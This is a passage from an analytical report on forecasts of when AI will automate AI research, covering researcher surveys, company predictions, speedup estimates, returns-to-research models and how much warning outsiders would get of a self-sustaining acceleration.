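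Larger groups of researchers have given much later dates. In a 2024 survey that Owen cites, over half of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044. The answers changed with the wording of the question, and individual estimates ranged from years to centuries. Respondents agreed more that AI research would be one of the harder jobs to automate fully.

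Members of the shadow evaluations team see open-ended research as the main remaining difficulty. They already expect fast progress on easily checked work, so further gains on benchmarks would not count against their view. If an agent wrote a paper that the original researchers would accept, that would be much stronger evidence against it, especially if it happened on several questions.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects a large acceleration eventually, but only after AI becomes considerably more capable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting eight-hour time horizons by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but too slow to reach eight hours by then.

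A few months later he extended METR's trend and expected a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026. In May, more than half a year before that date, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

### Dates from the companies

Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By that it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. OpenAI's target is more specific to research. According to The Indian Express, it wants to build by March 2028 an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. Neither company said, when giving these dates, which barrier it expects to fall last.

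Anthropic's earlier predictions about coding show how hard such claims can be to judge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Greenblatt thinks this did not happen, though that depends on what counts. At about that time, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, although it probably wrote most of the code they committed. So even if the prediction had been correct, it would have been a poor guide to the speed of research.

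In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described what would have to happen for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. Greenblatt compressed the timeline of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, to 60% of its length. He does not expect events to follow the resulting schedule, and put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

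Greenblatt expects agents to do worse on a company's real engineering tasks than on METR's, so he halves METR's time horizons before comparing them with the schedule. The last column shows the halved horizon where METR has a figure.

| Date | Engineers' speedup in the schedule | Tasks agents usually complete in the schedule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day | Claude Opus 4.6: about 6 hours |
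| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 8 hours |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months | At OpenAI, over half of successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed human help |
| December 2026 | Not given here | All research engineering | None yet |

Agents were close to the schedule in March. The June figure is only a lower bound, because METR's tasks are too short to measure two weeks of work. In September, OpenAI's agents often needed help with jobs of a few hours, which should not have happened if they could usually do many months of engineering alone. Anthropic's agents may differ, but its staff also told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people.

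In mid-2026, Anthropic's employees reported speedups of about 6 times, well ahead of the schedule. If these reports were accurate, engineers would be getting the expected speedup from AI that lacks the expected autonomy. But such self-reports are weak evidence, so the task lengths are a better guide to whether the schedule is holding.

Greenblatt would consider Anthropic's prediction clearly wrong if AI obviously still can't automate AI research at the start of July 2027. He himself expected that in early 2027 AI would make research engineers about twice as fast and usually complete a full day's work alone. If his halving rule is right, agents could already usually complete a full day's work alone by May 2026.

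### Which barrier comes last

Few forecasters state outright what would change their minds, so some entries in the last column follow from their arguments.

| Forecast | Last barrier | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's interviewees | Time and compute for experiments | Small experiments that reliably predict results in large models |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | Open-ended projects | Agents that beat people on projects lasting a month |
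| AI Futures Model | Taste, while compute is limited | A better estimate of how fast taste improves |
| Shadow evaluation team | Open-ended research | Several agent papers that the original researchers would accept |
| Greenblatt | Judgment | A real fourfold gain in productivity at an AI company |

The forecasts in the first and third rows are more alike than they look, because in both a company runs short of experiments once thinking is plentiful. Forethought's interviewees were unsure how much more a company could learn from the same compute by choosing experiments better. At the recent rate of progress on TasteVal, it could learn much more. Testing whether agents can predict large-scale results from small runs would therefore bear on both forecasts.

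The condition in Greenblatt's row comes from the title of Redwood Research's response to Anthropic's April survey. According to that title, a real fourfold gain would "radically shorten" the author's timelines. The post also asks Anthropic to publish the exact survey question, how long people spent answering it, and senior staff's estimates.

### Revisions after November

According to thezvi, METR's November assessment led many people to expect faster progress. Thezvi already expected faster progress and made only minor changes. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and he does not seem to have published a revised forecast since the assessment.

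Greenblatt's forecast fits his earlier view of how much AI helps individual researchers. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Greenblatt put the true gain in labour productivity from Mythos Preview at around 1.6 times. Under Ajeya Cotra's assumptions about labour and compute, that gain would make research about 1.26 times as fast on the same chips.

Cotra interprets METR's assessment as requiring 4 to 9 times as much labour. If she is right, Anthropic has since reached the fourfold gain in Redwood Research's title, though with newer models than Mythos Preview. But METR's range is wide, and at its low end AI speeds up progress by only about 1.2 times, the figure Greenblatt expected. Anthropic's promised analysis could narrow the range. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that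 it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research.

Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that Claude leads. In the passage thezvi quotes, he projects that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

That date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% about a year later. Shares approaching 100% usually follow an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through the same points reaches 90% as early as February 2027. Neither curve allows for the remaining work being harder. If Claude has taken over the easiest work first, growth could slow well before Claude leads the research on the most important parts of model training.

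Opinions about how AI progress compares with the *AI 2027* scenario have also shifted. In late 2025, Greenblatt looked at AI capabilities in general and judged that the world was somewhat behind the scenario. A year later, thezvi put progress several months ahead, based on the speedup inside Anthropic. These are different measures, and a company can be ahead of the scenario on speed while its agents still need people for the long, open-ended projects that the scenario expects them to take over next.

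## What would the remaining barriers mean for automating AI research?

Most of these forecasts give dates for one barrier at a time, but the effect of removing a barrier depends on which others remain. The invented 20-week project, for example, needed 8 weeks of coding, 7 weeks of waiting for runs and 5 weeks of deciding what to do.

### Three barriers in turn

If an agent codes 10 times faster, the project takes 12.8 weeks, a speedup of 1.56. If agents later make deciding three times faster too, by reading results immediately and suggesting sensible next steps, deciding takes 1.7 weeks and the project takes 9.5, a speedup of 2.1. If better choice of experiments then halves the run time from 7 weeks to 3.5, the project takes 6 weeks, an overall speedup of about 3.4.

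It would take 6 weeks whichever change came first. But each change looks more or less valuable depending on the order.

| Change | Weeks saved | Speedup if it comes first | Further speedup if it comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 10 times faster | 7.2 | 1.56 | 2.21 |
| Deciding 3 times faster | 3.3 | 1.20 | 1.56 |
| Half the run time | 3.5 | 1.21 | 1.59 |

The last change saves no more weeks than it would have saved earlier, but the project is much shorter by then. So a company that tries coding agents while everything else is still slow will measure a modest gain, and may underestimate how much the same agents will help later. There is also no single correct way to divide the 3.4 between the three changes.

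Partial progress on all three barriers can save more time than removing two of them completely. An agent that coded and decided instantly, but needed the same experiments, would finish in 7 weeks, a speedup of only 2.9 times. After the three partial changes, waiting takes up 59% of the remaining time, so further gains would have to come mainly from reducing it. A tenfold speedup would require the project to need less than two weeks of runs.

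### What eight times as much code implies

Companies don't publish how their researchers' time divides up like this. In a July 2026 note called *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate AI's effect on researchers from the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer that Anthropic had published.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI has sped up only the coding, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. He then varies the elasticity of substitution σ between code and the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking and writing. (The elasticity in the earlier section was between labour and compute.) The speedup U of the whole researcher is

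U = (0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1))

where g is how many times more code a researcher produces per hour of coding.

In one scenario, σ is 0.5, so extra code is of little use without more of the other work. Researchers therefore reduce coding from 50% of their hours to 17%. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast. The formula gives (0.5 × 23.3^(−0.5) + 0.5)^(−2), or 2.75.

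In the other scenario, σ is 3, so extra code can replace much of the other work. Researchers in this scenario spend 95% of their time coding. With nearly twice the hours, they need to code only 4.2 times as fast to reach the same total. The formula gives (0.5 × 4.22² + 0.5)^(1/2), or 3.07.

| | Complements (σ = 0.5) | Substitutes (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent coding | 17% | 95% |
| Code per hour of coding | 23 times | 4.2 times |
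| Researcher speedup | 2.75 | 3.07 |
| Researcher speedup if coding became twice as fast again | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The researcher's speedup hardly changes, although the implied coding speedup differs more than fivefold. This is partly a coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when code volume has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (e²), which is close to the 8-fold growth used here. If code volume had grown 20-fold, the researcher's speedup would be 3.4 in one scenario and 7.2 in the other.

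The last row shows why the elasticity still matters. If code and other work are complements, faster coding can add little further speedup, and even infinitely fast coding would make researchers only four times as fast. Better coding agents could keep speeding up research if the two are substitutes. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the share of time its researchers still spend coding.

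If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's estimates of the researcher speedup range from 2.33 to 2.66. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers seem to have written about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the range was wide. Dividing the eightfold figure by this ratio lowers the researcher speedup to between 1.84 and 2.08.

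Some of the extra code may also have little value, and Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that the increase in useful code could be closer to 2.5-fold. With an elasticity of 1, that would make researchers only about 1.6 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate is still a 2.5-fold speedup from coding agents alone. He notes that AI may speed up other work too, and that code volume rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level within two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code.

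Faster researchers still have to share the company's chips, so research and development as a whole speeds up less than they do. Using a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa estimates that making researchers 2.83 times as fast would make research and development 1.77 times as fast. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as fast.

### When research speeds itself up

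A 3.4-fold speedup, or even a 100-fold one, can happen once and then stop. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation might not sustain this acceleration, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the AI workforce improves.

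The returns to research effort, r, measure which of these effects is stronger. When growth is steady, r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour. Chan and colleagues write the growth rate of software quality A, after full automation, as

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β), with r = λ/β

Here λ measures how much extra labour adds, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. Research labour grows with A, because more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

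Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They average the results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.39, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. The other rows below change only λ.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 24% longer | 9.3 years |
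| 1 | The same | 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 1.4 years |

In the last row, progress speeds up more than tenfold, so a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. But the evidence for an r above 1 is weak, because the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The calculation also depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
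|---|---|
| AI does all of the research | The formula does not apply yet |
| Compute and data never run short | Progress is slower |
| Doubling software quality doubles the effective number of researchers | Progress could be faster or slower |
| Results from years of rapidly growing compute also hold on fixed chips | The true r is probably lower |
| Pretraining captures the important improvements | The true r is probably higher |
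| The number of published authors measures research labour | The true r could be higher or lower |

The formula also leaves out the time experiments take. In the 17-month scenario, the third doubling would take 2.6 months, but the largest training runs can last three months or more. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, enough for five three-day experiments in a row. So even if r were well above 1, progress could fall far behind this schedule unless agents found ways to improve models without long runs. Chan and colleagues also accept that r must eventually drop below 1 because of physical limits.

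### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether today's AI already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They don't assume full automation. Their condition multiplies three links:

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the last link, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. To sustain acceleration, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

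The middle link is the hardest to measure. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If AI gave no speedup in February 2025, a fourfold gain over 16 points means productivity rose about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

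Even the 9% is probably too high as an average for the whole period. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. It also describes people's output, but research also depends on compute. Under the formula Kwa borrows from Greenblatt, a fourfold gain for researchers would raise research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

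However, an average since early 2025 provides little information about the newest models. Staff estimates doubled from Mythos 5 to the newest internal model. Taken at face value, that doubling would pass the threshold if the newest model were less than 4.5 points better, but the staff polls are weak evidence.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If the return to research were 1.9, the top estimate in Chan and colleagues' range, each point would need to add only about 8%. The comparison is rough, because Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort, while the estimates of the return count only labour. Still, a plausible change in one input could reverse their conclusion.

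In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's co-authors describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback, and that such feedback can begin before any acceleration is visible. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast as before because of a large but one-off gain from AI.

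### If people still choose the problems

Agents might take over coding, running experiments and most routine decisions, while people continue to choose the problems and judge the results. This would happen if models' judgment about which problems to work on improved slowly, or if companies kept those decisions for people. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading this way, at least for now, and expects that a company of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or more.

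Progress could become much faster, but human decisions would limit it. If the invented project still needed five weeks of human decisions and everything else were instant, the project would finish four times as fast. More capable agents would not shorten those five weeks, so each new model would add less than the last. Companies would also have to find ways to use the extra output. Anthropic already has more new ideas, tools and simulations than it can pursue.

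Outsiders would probably get the most warning in this case. The people making the decisions would know how quickly the work was changing, and assessors could interview them. Researchers could also watch for the speedup to level off.

The warning could still come late, because released models alone don't clearly show the present acceleration, as thezvi notes.

Anthropic describes an even slower future, in which the capability trend stalls. It thinks this would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, but considers it unlikely.

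### If computing power sets the pace

AI might instead learn to do all the research, including choosing problems, but still have to wait for experiments. This would happen if judgment stopped being a barrier but labour remained a poor substitute for compute. The project would then take 7 weeks with its original experiments, or 3.5 weeks with better ones.

There would be plenty of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do what a person does in a day. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. But most of them would have little to do if they had to share a fixed supply of chips for experiments, and running them would also take up many of the same chips.

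Progress would still speed up as companies bought more chips. Kwa estimates that tripling compute each year would alone raise research input by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Companies can also earn more from better models and spend the money on chips, which creates a slower feedback loop through the economy. Local opposition can interrupt this loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that US developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance.

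Outsiders could estimate how much computing a company had, and so roughly how fast the company could go, because a large data centre and its power supply are hard to hide. But they could not see what the company used the computing for, or when AI took over the last human tasks. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos.

A company might also reach its warning threshold late if it counts only the speedup from AI. Suppose compute grows eightfold in two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as fast. By Kwa's calculation, research would be about five times as fast in total, but AI's contribution would have only just reached a twofold speedup, the level at which Anthropic's threshold applies.

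### If acceleration sustains itself

AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips only if no remaining barrier cancelled the gains from better AI. Small experiments would have to predict results in large models, agents would have to choose good problems, and training time would have to keep falling. Company rules and human review would also have to keep pace with the research or be removed.

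One barrier that doesn't shrink can end the acceleration, a result Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a training method has two parts that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that part's computing to zero, the whole method would become only twice as efficient. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing instead of time.

The acceleration might also stay narrow. Agents could quickly get better at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms, where success is easy to check, but improve more slowly at most other work. Outsiders would see striking results in a few fields and might misjudge progress in the rest. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term, but add that a narrow system might discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

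Self-sustaining acceleration would give outsiders the least warning. In the scenario with an r of 1.39, progress would be only 1.7 times as fast after eight months of full automation. Outsiders would find that hard to recognise, since 1.7 falls within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's present acceleration. Progress would reach three times its starting pace after about a year, and would pass ten times that starting pace within another five months.

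METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If a similar assessment began when progress was three times as fast, progress would be almost five times as fast by the time it ended. Better early warning would require regular figures from inside the companies, such as AI's share of research contributions and how the companies divide spending between people, experiments and agents. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making such reports compulsory.

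However, publishing those figures in detail could reveal what drives the speedup and help other companies accelerate too, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's report. If other companies did accelerate, everyone would have less time to prepare.
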